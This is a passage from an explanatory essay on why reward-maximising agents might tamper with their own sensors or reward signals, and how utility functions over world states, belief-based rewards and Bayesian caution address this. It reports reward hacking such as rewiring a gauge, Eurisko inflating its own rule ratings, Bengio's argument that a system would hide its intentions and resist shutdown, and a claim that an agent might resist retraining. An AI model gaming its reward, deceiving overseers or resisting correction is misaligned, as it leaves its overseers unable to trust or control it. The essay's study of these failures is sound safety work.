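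Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply the survival argument to modern AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They compare a reward-trained system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and understands its strength, it can take the fish. Likewise, a system that could write to the memory where its rewards are stored could give itself the maximum reward at every step, for as long as nobody switched it off. They argue that the prospect of doing so gives the system a reason to preserve itself, and to hide its intentions until it can prevent a shutdown. The argument assumes that training produces a system that plans to maximise reward far into the future. A system that had learned to value the tasks themselves would not have this reason to avoid shutdown.

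### Expected utility and expected perception of utility

Ring and Orseau's first three agents have utilities that depend on observations, but an agent with a state-based utility function can also choose to deceive itself. JGWeissman (2010) had shown this a year earlier in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*.

JGWeissman imagines an agent with a utility function over states of the universe and a procedure, CalculateUtility, that works out its value from whatever the agent currently knows. The programmer tells the agent to choose the action after which it expects this procedure to return the highest number. Suppose it has two options:

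- With option A, the agent will come to believe that the world is in a state worth 10, while the true state is worth 1.
- With option B, the agent will bring about a state worth 6, and will know it.

The agent predicts that CalculateUtility will return 10 after A and 6 after B, so it chooses A and ends up with a world worth 1. When it chooses, it correctly understands both outcomes, and its utility function correctly ranks B above A. It still chooses A because the programmer told it to compare the numbers it will calculate later.

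JGWeissman's remedy is to have the agent score predicted outcomes with its present calculation. Option A then scores 1 and option B scores 6, so the agent chooses B. Now suppose A produces the false belief with probability q, and otherwise the agent sees that the world is worth 1. Under the first rule, A is worth 10q + (1 − q), so the agent chooses it whenever q is above 5/9. Under JGWeissman's rule, A is worth 1 whatever q is.

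The difference can be written in the terms used for the cold store:

$$\text{expected utility of } a = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, a)\, U(s)$$

$$\text{expected perceived utility of } a = \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a)\, \hat{U}(h')$$

Here h′ is a record the agent might have later, and Û(h′) is the utility it would then estimate from that record. If the record is complete and the agent always updates its beliefs correctly, the two sums are equal. In the earlier example, the gauge reads "cold" on 81 per cent of mornings, and the agent then estimates about 0.99. On the other 19 per cent it reads "warm", and the agent estimates 0. These estimates average 0.80, which is the share of mornings when the store is cold.

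The sums for perceived utility and expected utility differ when an action damages the record or the way the agent interprets it. A program that rewires the gauge and erases its record of doing so will estimate its utility at 0.99, even though the room is warm. If it runs the compressor instead, its estimate will average only 0.80. A program that maximises perceived utility will therefore rewire the gauge and erase the record, while one that maximises expected utility will run the compressor.

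Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar contrast for an agent whose rewards come from a box that scores what is happening. If designers tell the agent to get a high output from the box, it has a reason to hack the box. If the agent instead runs the predicted outcomes of its plans through the box before acting, the intact box evaluates any plan to hack it, and there is no reason to expect a high score for that plan. They compare the mistake in the first design to confusing the use of a word with its mention, since the agent should use the utility function to evaluate plans, not aim for a high future output from it.

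The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) reaches the same conclusion by considering when an agent evaluates its actions. An agent that scores an action after taking it can get a high score by corrupting the scorer, but this is harder if it scores the action beforehand. Tomasik uses this difference to explain why some people refuse Nozick's experience machine. The machine would make them believe that their families were happy, but they judge the offer by what they care about now, which includes the actual families they would leave behind.

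### What the agent maximises

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove results of this kind for agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, and they prove that replacing the function is an optimal policy for it. Afterwards it might care only about surviving, or not care whether anyone shuts it down. A "realistic" agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current utility function. It makes only harmless changes, because a future self that was satisfied with every game would stop trying to win. An "ignorant" agent does not consider how the change will affect its later behaviour, so it is indifferent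 to the change and may make it by accident.

Some agents fall between these types. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* considers one that scores each moment by the utility function it has at that moment. It would accept maximal utility forever in exchange for becoming a simpleton only if the future gain outweighed the loss by its present standard. Heinisch compares it to people who choose bliss over the power to pursue their goals, especially when their prospects are poor.

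An agent that judges its options by its current utility function can still choose to deceive itself if that function is about a signal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software so that the software gives reward for lost games. If the program's current utility is the reward it receives, that tampering has high utility. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box for the same reason, without ever changing its goal.

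These results are about agents that succeed in maximising something, but trained agents can also tamper because they have learned badly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving three artificial "needs", such as the need to see something new. Some of the agents also had an action that reset all their needs at once. An episode that failed the task could earn at most 0.75, however often the agent pressed reset. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and also finishing the task. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failed agents were still acting almost at random. In a follow-up experiment with a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run learned the task.

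Metoyer's agents gave up a reward they could have had. An agent has a real preference for self-deception when false evidence or a false belief would raise the quantity it maximises above what it expects from honest success. That quantity may be a reward, a goal defined over observations, or the later result of a utility calculation. Greater intelligence does not remove the preference. Ring and Orseau's four agents all have unlimited computing power and plan with the same equations, and three of them use the box. They add that even a Gödel machine could still use it. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. A more intelligent agent with such a goal would probably find the box sooner.

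## Does a utility function over states remove the wish for self-deception?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker falsifies its reward because it values a false signal as much as a true one. An agent whose utility depends on the room's temperature has no such reason, provided it scores its plans before it acts, as JGWeissman recommended. Several researchers have gone further and argued that such an agent would protect its sensors. Their arguments are strong for an agent that already has a correct description of what it wants. That description is much harder to write for an agent that has not yet learned what its world contains.

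### Counterfeit utility

The argument predates the delusion box. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. A corrupted measurement system produces counterfeit utility, which is a high score without the achievement it normally reflects.

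Human institutions have the same problem. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists several examples. Forgers print money without producing anything that people would pay for. Students break into school computers to change their grades. Some teachers helped students cheat once their own pay depended on the test results. Companies buy favourable reviews of their products.

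Eurisko, an early AI program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, did something similar. It could change its own rules and goals, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it earned a very high rating for work it had not done. On another occasion, Eurisko began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. In response, Lenat moved the scoring code to where the program could not change it.

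Omohundro expected more capable machines to avoid such tricks without a barrier. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, a chess machine's utility is the number of games it will win in the future, and it keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could raise the count without playing, but it would first use its model of the world to predict the result. It would find that a version of itself that spends its time adding to the counter wins fewer games, so it would reject the plan and work hard to prevent this kind of corruption.

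The answer depends largely on how the designer words the goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a machine told to make its counter of chess wins as big as possible can simply increment the counter. A machine that had evolved to play chess, with no access to its own workings, might well have ended up with this goal instead of the goal of winning, because the counter would always have risen with the wins.

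An agent that cares about the world also has a reason to guard against deception by others. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects rational systems to try to detect deception and resist manipulation. A cold-store program that wants a cold room would therefore watch the contractor who tampers with the gauge, while one that wants the gauge to read "cold" would welcome tampering that produced that reading.

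Yampolskiy thinks this reasoning is too optimistic because it assumes that the agent can predict the effects of changing itself. He argues that if it predicts them correctly 99 per cent of the time, one self-modification in a hundred will be a mistake, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second will go wrong almost immediately. The calculation is unconvincing, since few of those decisions would be about self-modification and many mistakes would be harmless. But Omohundro's chess machine does rely on a correct model of what "winning" means and of what its actions will do, and an agent with no wish to deceive itself could still do so by accident if that model is wrong.

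### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard turned this line of thought into mathematics as a reply to Ring and Orseau. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then computes its utility from the hidden states of that model. For the first step, it picks the model q that best combines simplicity with fit to the history h:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

Here ρ(q) is the model's prior probability, which halves with each unit of length added to the program that expresses it. P(h | q) is the probability that the model would produce the agent's observations, given its actions. For example, if a sensor reads 1 with probability 0.8 under a model, the sequence 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second step calculates estimated utility using the sum described earlier, which weights each possible hidden history of the model by its probability.

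Hibbard compares this to watching a film. The viewer sees things that are not happening, but uses them to update a model of a make-believe world and leaves the model of the real world unchanged. Hibbard's concern for the dogs in the kitchen depends only on the real-world model, so a film about happy dogs does nothing to satisfy it.

An agent can treat its own fakes this way only if it considers its actions as well as its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker considers only its observations, but Hibbard's agent also has a record of ordering the fake, so it can learn nothing about the room from the reading. This difference explains how the two results can be consistent.

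### An agent that leaves its sensors alone

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. They change at every step according to these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \ \text{ with probability } 0.99, \text{ otherwise the opposite}$$

$$r_t = s_{t-1} \qquad\qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has two sensors. One shows s and the other shows v, but neither shows r. At each step the agent guesses r, and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also overwrite both sensor readings with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box. Its actions don't affect the three variables themselves.

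At first, the agent doesn't know that r exists. During a training period, it has a different utility function that rewards it for learning about the world. It finds that the two sensor readings usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four possible combinations, so they can't generate a seven-step cycle on their own. The agent also finds that if it overwrites the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without the interruption, so the position in the cycle must be stored somewhere that the sensors don't show.

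Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the true rules, since they are the simplest ones that fit. A short computer search supports this. Hibbard tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The argument is not a proof, because a run of coincidences could always lead the agent to a different model. For instance, the random changes in s might coincide with one of the agent's actions.

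Once training ends, the agent's utility depends on its guesses about r. Its estimated utility is the probability it gives to r being true if it guesses "true", or to r being false if it guesses "false". The agent does best when one of these probabilities is close to 1. Its model predicts that overwriting the sensors would hide s and v and make its later estimates of r less accurate, so the agent leaves the sensors alone. Hibbard presents this argument as a proof for the example.

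The agent can't do well just by becoming confident, for the reason Kaelbling and colleagues gave. Its model is correct and its record is complete, so its confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that could damage its own record would also need JGWeissman's rule.

### What blindness costs

Hibbard's rules determine how much the agent would lose by blinding itself. Since r always equals the previous value of s, an agent that watches its sensors knows each answer in advance and is always right. Now suppose it has worked out all three variables and then stops looking. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that s takes the unexpected value, and the error carries over into later values. Two errors that affect the same value cancel out, so the agent's best guess is right whenever the number of relevant errors is even:

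$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1 + 0.98^{k}}{2}$$

Here k is the number of unseen steps at which an error would affect the value the agent is guessing. Because of how the variables feed into one another, this is four steps in every seven.

| Consecutive readings missed | Steps that matter (k) | Probability that the next guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.83 |
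| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.50 |

In the long run, the blind agent does no better than someone tossing a coin. It also gains nothing from being blind, since its utility doesn't depend on what the sensors show.

However, missing five readings in a row lowers the agent's expected utility by only about 0.11 in total, and the agent knows the next answer from its first new reading. Because it values sight only for the correct guesses that sight makes possible, it would accept a plan that required five steps of blindness if the plan gained more than 0.11 in some other way.

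In Hibbard's second example, the agent's sensor directly shows the variable its goal is about. The variable keeps each value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to guess each value one step ahead. An agent that watches the sensor can be certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average score is 0.875. If it permanently overwrites the sensor, its average score is 0.5. Faking the reading gains nothing even here, because the score depends on matching the variable itself.

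### When the agent has no reason to look

Hibbard acknowledges an important limit. An agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict everything without looking. In the first example, the blind agent would have kept guessing correctly forever if there had been no random errors. Falsifying its sensors would neither help nor harm such an agent, so it might overwrite them for some trivial convenience.

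Information is also useless to an agent that can't act on it. Suppose the cold-store program can call a repairer who always gets the room cold in time, and each call subtracts half the value of a cold morning. Out of 10,000 mornings, the store would be warm on 2,000 without a repair, and the gauge correctly reads "warm" on 1,900 of these. If the program calls whenever the gauge reads "warm", the store is cold on 9,900 mornings and the calls subtract the equivalent of 950, leaving 8,950. If it has rewired the gauge, it does best never to call, which leaves 8,000. The unaltered gauge is therefore worth 950 cold mornings to the program. If there were no repairer and the program could do nothing else differently, the gauge would be worth nothing to it.

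A utility function over states removes the direct reward for self-deception, but an agent's motive to keep its sensors working depends on its circumstances. That motive will usually be strong in a messy and changeable world, where the agent needs fresh information for almost everything it does. Hibbard suggests that agents with a model of their own hardware might even improve their ability to observe.

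Hibbard also proves that the agent will not rewrite its own utility function to enjoy self-delusion later. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Hibbard's case against self-delusion itself is less general because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, it shows how the method works in specific examples only.

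### Reward agents and utility agents

Everitt and Hutter express the same contrast in two short formulas. B stands for the agent's own probabilities, a for an action, s for the resulting state and r for the reward the agent receives. A reward agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

and a utility agent chooses the action with the highest value of

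$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

The reward agent predicts the state that each action will produce, then the reward it will receive in that state, and averages the rewards. The utility agent also predicts the state, but then applies its utility function u to that state. The reward signal does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so changing the signal can't raise the value of any action unless it also changes the state in a way that increases u.

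In the cold store, suppose the reward is 1 for a "cold" reading and 0 for a "warm" one, and u is 1 for a cold room and 0 for a warm one. As before, when the compressor runs, the room is cold 80 per cent of the time and the gauge reads "cold" 81 per cent of the time. If the program instead rewires the gauge and leaves the compressor off, the room is always warm.

| Action | Value to the reward agent | Value to the utility agent |
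|---|---|---|
| Run the compressor | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Rewire the gauge and leave the compressor off | 1 | 0 |

The reward agent and the utility agent have the same beliefs about what each action would do, and they value honest work almost equally. Everitt and Hutter compare them to people deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine, which the reward agent would enter and the utility agent would refuse.

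These formulas cover a single action followed by a single reward. A utility agent then has no later decisions to make, so it has no use for a working sensor after it acts. Hibbard's agent makes a sequence of guesses, which gives it a reason to keep its sensors working. The agent has no incentive in either setting to fake a reading for its own sake.

Everitt and Hutter think the utility agent's main drawback is that someone has to write u. The owner of a reward agent only has to reward it when satisfied with the results. The designer of a utility agent must specify in advance how good every state is, which is difficult for a task as vague as making people happy. The function must also work with the agent's own representation of the world. If that representation is inside a neural network, the designer may not be able to tell which part of it represents a person, let alone a happy person.

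### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues look for a compromise in which the agent still maximises a reward, but its beliefs determine the reward. In their example, a self-driving car with a faulty satellite receiver stops because its reward depends on the position the receiver reports. If the reward depended on where the car believed it was, the car would get no reward from a report it knew to be false.

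They illustrate this with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and the reward function takes this same view as its input. One special square adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to its camera lens, so the fake follows the agent around. By visiting that square repeatedly, the agent can fill its view with fake diamonds. It can then walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward without moving a diamond.

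One remedy is to define the reward function over the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, the agent could get reward only if it steps up, then right, and then stops, which delivers the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed strategy reliably does the task, but a designer who knew the strategy could program it directly. Daniel Dewey proposed a more flexible version in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Under a well-designed utility function over histories, signs of tampering would count as evidence that the sensors are unreliable, so readings from a tampered sensor would add little utility.

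Belief-based rewards get a similar result by using a summary that the agent already has. To plan, the agent needs a predictive model, which turns its history into a belief state and uses that to predict future observations. In the grid world, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, which makes the real squares visible again. To predict what the agent will see then, the model must track where the real diamonds are. A reward function computed from the belief state can therefore reward the agent for real diamonds even while its view is full of fakes.

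Everitt and colleagues use the term "belief-based rewards", which can be confused with belief-based utility in economics, where being confident is valuable in itself. They use the agent's beliefs as evidence about the diamonds. But their reward function takes those beliefs as input, so the agent might still gain by changing how it forms or stores them.

They illustrate the danger with two models that represent the same belief differently. Suppose the cold-store program is 90 per cent sure that the room is cold and stores this as (0.9, 0.1), with the probability of "cold" first. The reward function returns the first number. After retraining, a new model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function now returns 0.1 when the program is 90 per cent sure that the room is cold, and 0.9 when it is 90 per cent sure that the room is warm. The change in how the belief is stored has reversed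 the program's goal, although nothing in the room has changed.

According to Claim 8 in the paper, an agent that expects its later self to act on a different predictive model may have a reason to preserve its present one. It might then resist an owner who wanted to retrain it on better data. According to Claim 9, an agent that plans as though it will always use its current model has no reason to influence its future model, so it will neither corrupt that model nor defend it. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that nothing outside the agent responds directly to its model or beliefs.

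The reward function may still score the agent's beliefs incorrectly. For example, it might be trained on the program's belief states from ordinary mornings. On the first morning that ice covers the gauge, the program may have an unfamiliar belief state that correctly represents a warm room, and the reward function may give that state a high score by mistake. A program that maximises this reward would then have a reason to pack ice around the gauge every day, and it would get counterfeit utility without deceiving itself about the room.

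Everitt and colleagues think this problem is solvable in principle, because an agent of the kind in Claim 9 does not tamper with its predictive model and its beliefs keep the same meaning. The designer still has to find out what those beliefs mean. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, which a model trained to predict observations will include only if it affects some possible future observation. If no sensor ever responds to the temperature at the centre of the meat, the model need not represent it. A reward function can help by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task, which encourages the agent to gather evidence that it has.

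### Naming something the agent has not yet learned

Reading an agent's beliefs and writing a utility function for it are both difficult because someone has to connect a goal people understand to a variable in a model the agent builds for itself.

Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function directly in terms of the board. If nobody knows anything about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls in between. For this case, Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification to match against its model once it has learned one. The specification for "John Smith is healthy" might include a name, an address, photographs and a description of good health, and the agent would look for a part of its model that fits them. Hibbard thinks people do something like this when they learn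 about the world as children and then attach their feelings to parts of it, such as their mothers.

In the example with three variables, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed" by either sensor. This works because the agent's model contains exactly one such variable. If there were none, the agent would have no goal, and if there were two, it would not know which to pursue. Hibbard proposes that an agent keep learning until something in its model matches the specification, or else fail, and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that will find a match.

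The greater danger is that the cold-store program could match its specification to the wrong variable in its model. After some experience, that model might contain separate variables for the air temperature, the temperature of the meat and the position of the gauge's needle. If the specification is "whatever makes the gauge read 'cold'", the needle's position fits at least as well as the air temperature. If the program chooses the needle's position, it will rewire the gauge, even though it has a state-based utility function, a correct model and no false beliefs. To the owner, this looks the same as wireheading. Hibbard's proof would still apply, but it would show only that the program protects its view of the needle.

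### When the model changes

An agent that has found the right match can lose it by learning more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning, it faces an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers have taught it classical physics and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its utility function may refer to nothing in its new model.

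An agent that cares only about its observations avoids this problem, since its sensors send the same kinds of signal whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about changes in the world and because the agent might manipulate the signal.

Instead, de Blanc tries to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. The idea is to find a function φ that gives, for each new state, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then an average over the old ones:

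$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s} \varphi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

De Blanc chooses φ together with a translation in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as using the new model alone. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

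In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a good translation from ten random starting points, and the best result is shown below. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

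| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the right-hand end looks different from every other cell. The other goal becomes blurred, so the agent now gets about half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, and the old model doesn't determine whether that is correct.

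De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same. More fundamentally, it matches states by how they behave and what the agent would observe in them, so it has no basis for treating two new states differently if they are alike in both respects, even if the difference between them matters greatly to the designer.

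Yampolskiy suggests that a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. An agent that judged the change by its present utility function would have no motive for this. But that function has to be able to evaluate the change, and in an ontological crisis it may not be able to. Demski and Garrabrant add that any agent smaller than its world needs high-level models containing objects such as tables and chairs. A goal about such objects is at risk whenever a better model divides the world into different objects.

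### The pointers problem

Human goals have this difficulty too, which matters for any AI system meant to serve them. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer. Nobody directly perceives another person's happiness, or even a tree, since the eye receives only light. Statisticians call a quantity that is inferred but not observed a latent variable. Wentworth claims that human values are a function of the latent variables in human models of the world.

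These values seem to have two features that are hard to reconcile. People want their friends to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. Yet the things they value are objects in their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing the person that the ghosts are happy would not help, because that is not what they want. But if there are no ghosts, nothing the AI does to the world can satisfy the wish either.

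Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables refer to, and what "refer" means here. The name comes from earlier posts by Abram Demski. Wentworth compares latent variables to pointers because, to the agent using the model, they seem to be real things it can learn more about.

An AI that ignores the problem can end up serving people's estimates instead of their values. Suppose it tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but few of the pictures show signs of it. The person ranks that world low only when a picture includes news coverage of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want such killings to stay out of the news.

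The person could instead rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions. This applies JGWeissman's rule to a human judge, who evaluates each plan before seeing its results. It would work for someone with unlimited time and an accurate model of the world. But real people can't foresee everything an action will cause, and some actions may not fit into their model at all. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from before modern science.

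Watching how people behave doesn't settle the question either. People choose according to their estimates, so their choices don't show what they would want if the estimates were wrong. Their choices also don't show how much they care about things they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

An AI that uses the person's own model of the world inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. De Blanc's translation is one possible response, but it requires access to both models, and nobody has a written copy of the model in a person's head. Wentworth regarded this problem as the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values.

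Wentworth offers a reason for hope. Some latent variables correspond to patterns that any good model would contain. Trees are an example, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien with a completely different way of thinking could discover this. If an AI could recognise such patterns and match them to human concepts, its utility function could refer to trees without copying anyone's whole world model. By this standard, the temperature of a cold store should be among the easier goals to specify, and probably easier than human happiness, because anyone who wants to predict how fast food spoils will need something like it.

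The ghost example also shows that not everyone with a false belief is deceived about success in the sense used here. A stuck gauge can deceive the cold-store program because the store has a real temperature, which the program can estimate wrongly. Someone who believes that the ghosts are happy is mistaken about whether ghosts exist. But there is no actual ghost happiness to compare with that person's estimate, so it is unclear what the person's actual utility would be.

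## How can an agent judge its progress when its evidence may be false?

An agent that wants the room to be cold gains nothing from a false temperature reading, but it can still be misled by one. The agent never sees its actual utility, so it must rely on an estimate. But it can account for the possibility of false evidence in its calculations and work out how much another check would be worth.

### What a run of perfect readings shows

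Suppose the cold-store program takes over an unfamiliar store. From experience with similar stores, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the room being cold. An honest gauge reads "cold" with probability 0.95 when the room is cold and 0.10 when it is warm. Some contractors feed their gauges a permanent "cold" signal, and the program puts the chance of this at 0.2, whatever the room's temperature. For simplicity, assume that the room stays as it is while the program takes readings, and that an honest gauge's errors are independent.

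By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that observation in that state. In a cold room, the gauge reads "cold" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96, allowing for both kinds of gauge. In a warm room, the figure is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. After one "cold" reading, therefore,

$$P(\text{cold} \mid \text{one reading}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.96}{0.7 \times 0.96 + 0.3 \times 0.28} = \frac{0.672}{0.756} = \frac{8}{9}$$

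After n "cold" readings in a row, the same rule gives

$$P(\text{cold} \mid n) = \frac{0.7\,(0.8 \times 0.95^{n} + 0.2)}{0.7\,(0.8 \times 0.95^{n} + 0.2) + 0.3\,(0.8 \times 0.10^{n} + 0.2)}$$

The table compares this cautious program with a trusting one, which uses the same figures but leaves out the possibility of a fed gauge.

| "Cold" readings in a row | Cautious program: probability that the gauge is fed | Cautious program: probability that the room is cold | Trusting program: probability that the room is cold |
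|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.889 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.911 | 0.9995 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Almost 1 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 | Almost 1 |

The cautious program is most confident that the room is cold after two readings, and each further "cold" reading makes it less confident. If the room is cold and the gauge is not being fed, about one reading in twenty should be "warm", so the chance of fifty "cold" readings in a row is only about 1 in 13. A fed gauge reads "cold" every time. As the program becomes surer that the gauge is fed, the readings count for less as evidence about the room, and its estimate falls back towards the 0.7 it started with.

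A "warm" reading can make the program more confident that the room is cold. A fed gauge never reads "warm", so one such reading proves that the gauge is honest, and the program can then give the "cold" readings full weight. The cautious program's probability that the room is cold is 0.991 after three "cold" readings and one "warm", compared with 0.909 after four "cold" readings.

The trusting program calculates correctly. It compares a cold room with a warm one and assumes in both cases that the gauge is working normally, so every "cold" reading favours the cold room. Fifty in a row should be surprising, but Bayes' rule only moves probability between the explanations in the program's model, and the model doesn't include the possibility that the gauge is being fed false readings.

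### What an inspection is worth

Suppose a repairer can always get the room cold, at a cost of 0.2. If p is the program's probability that the room is already cold, leaving the room alone is worth p and calling the repairer is worth 0.8. The program will therefore leave the room alone whenever p is above 0.8. A perfect inspection would let it call the repairer only when the room is warm, so the inspection is worth

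$$p + 0.8\,(1 - p) - \max(p,\ 0.8)$$

After one "cold" reading, the cautious program's expected value is 0.889 if it leaves the room alone and 0.978 if it inspects first, so inspecting adds 0.089. For the trusting program, which has p = 0.957, the same inspection adds 0.035. If inspecting also deducts 0.05, only the cautious program inspects.

If the cautious program's figures are correct, then over 10,000 stores with one "cold" reading each, the trusting program leaves 1,111 rooms warm and ends with a total utility of 8,889. The cautious program loses 500 units of utility to inspections and 222 to repairs, and ends with 9,278.

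More readings widen the gap. After three, an inspection is worth 0.071 to the cautious program and 0.0004 to the trusting one. After the 34th "cold" reading in a row, the cautious program's estimate drops below 0.8, and it would call the repairer without an inspection even though the gauge has never read "warm". After fifty readings, an inspection is worth 0.15 to it, because it might prevent an unnecessary repair. The trusting program undervalues the inspection that would correct its mistake about the gauge, because that mistake makes it overconfident.

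### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note of 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence when a probability based on part of it is also correct, relative to that part. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer for an agent that must choose an act $A_j$ without knowing which hypothesis $H_i$ is true. The utility of each combination is $u_{ij}$, and a free experiment will give one of the results $E_k$. Good's inequality is

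$$\sum_{k} \max_{j} \sum_{i} P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ \ge\ \; \max_{j} \sum_{k} \sum_{i} P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent sees the result and then chooses the best act for it, while on the right it chooses a single act to use whatever the result. An agent that looks first can still choose the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless one act is best whatever the result.

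Free evidence raises expected utility, but it also creates cases of deception that would not otherwise have occurred. In the cold store example, a program that has taken no readings would call the repairer every time, for a total utility of 8,000 over 10,000 stores. If it takes one free reading first, the gauge reads "warm" in 2,440 stores, and calling the repairer there is worth 1,952. The gauge reads "cold" in the other 7,560, and the program leaves those alone. Of these, 6,720 really are cold, which adds 6,720 and brings the total to 8,672. The remaining 840 are warm, and the program would have done better there without the reading, because it would have called the repairer.

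The theorem also shows when a reading is worthless. Suppose the cautious program has had twenty "cold" readings and can take one more. If the gauge reads "cold", the estimate falls from 0.850 to 0.846, which is still above 0.8. If it reads "warm", the program becomes almost certain that the gauge is honest and the room is cold. The program would leave the room alone in either case, so the extra reading is worthless even though it might greatly change the program's beliefs.

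### The conditions of the theorem

*The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) lists the assumptions behind Good's proof. The experiment must be free, and it must not change the state in any way that matters. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he has just lit it, but his test has used up the match. A program that tested its gauge by letting the room warm up would make a similar mistake.

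The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner has no reason to want the result, and neither does a person who reasons correctly but compulsively chooses the worst option.

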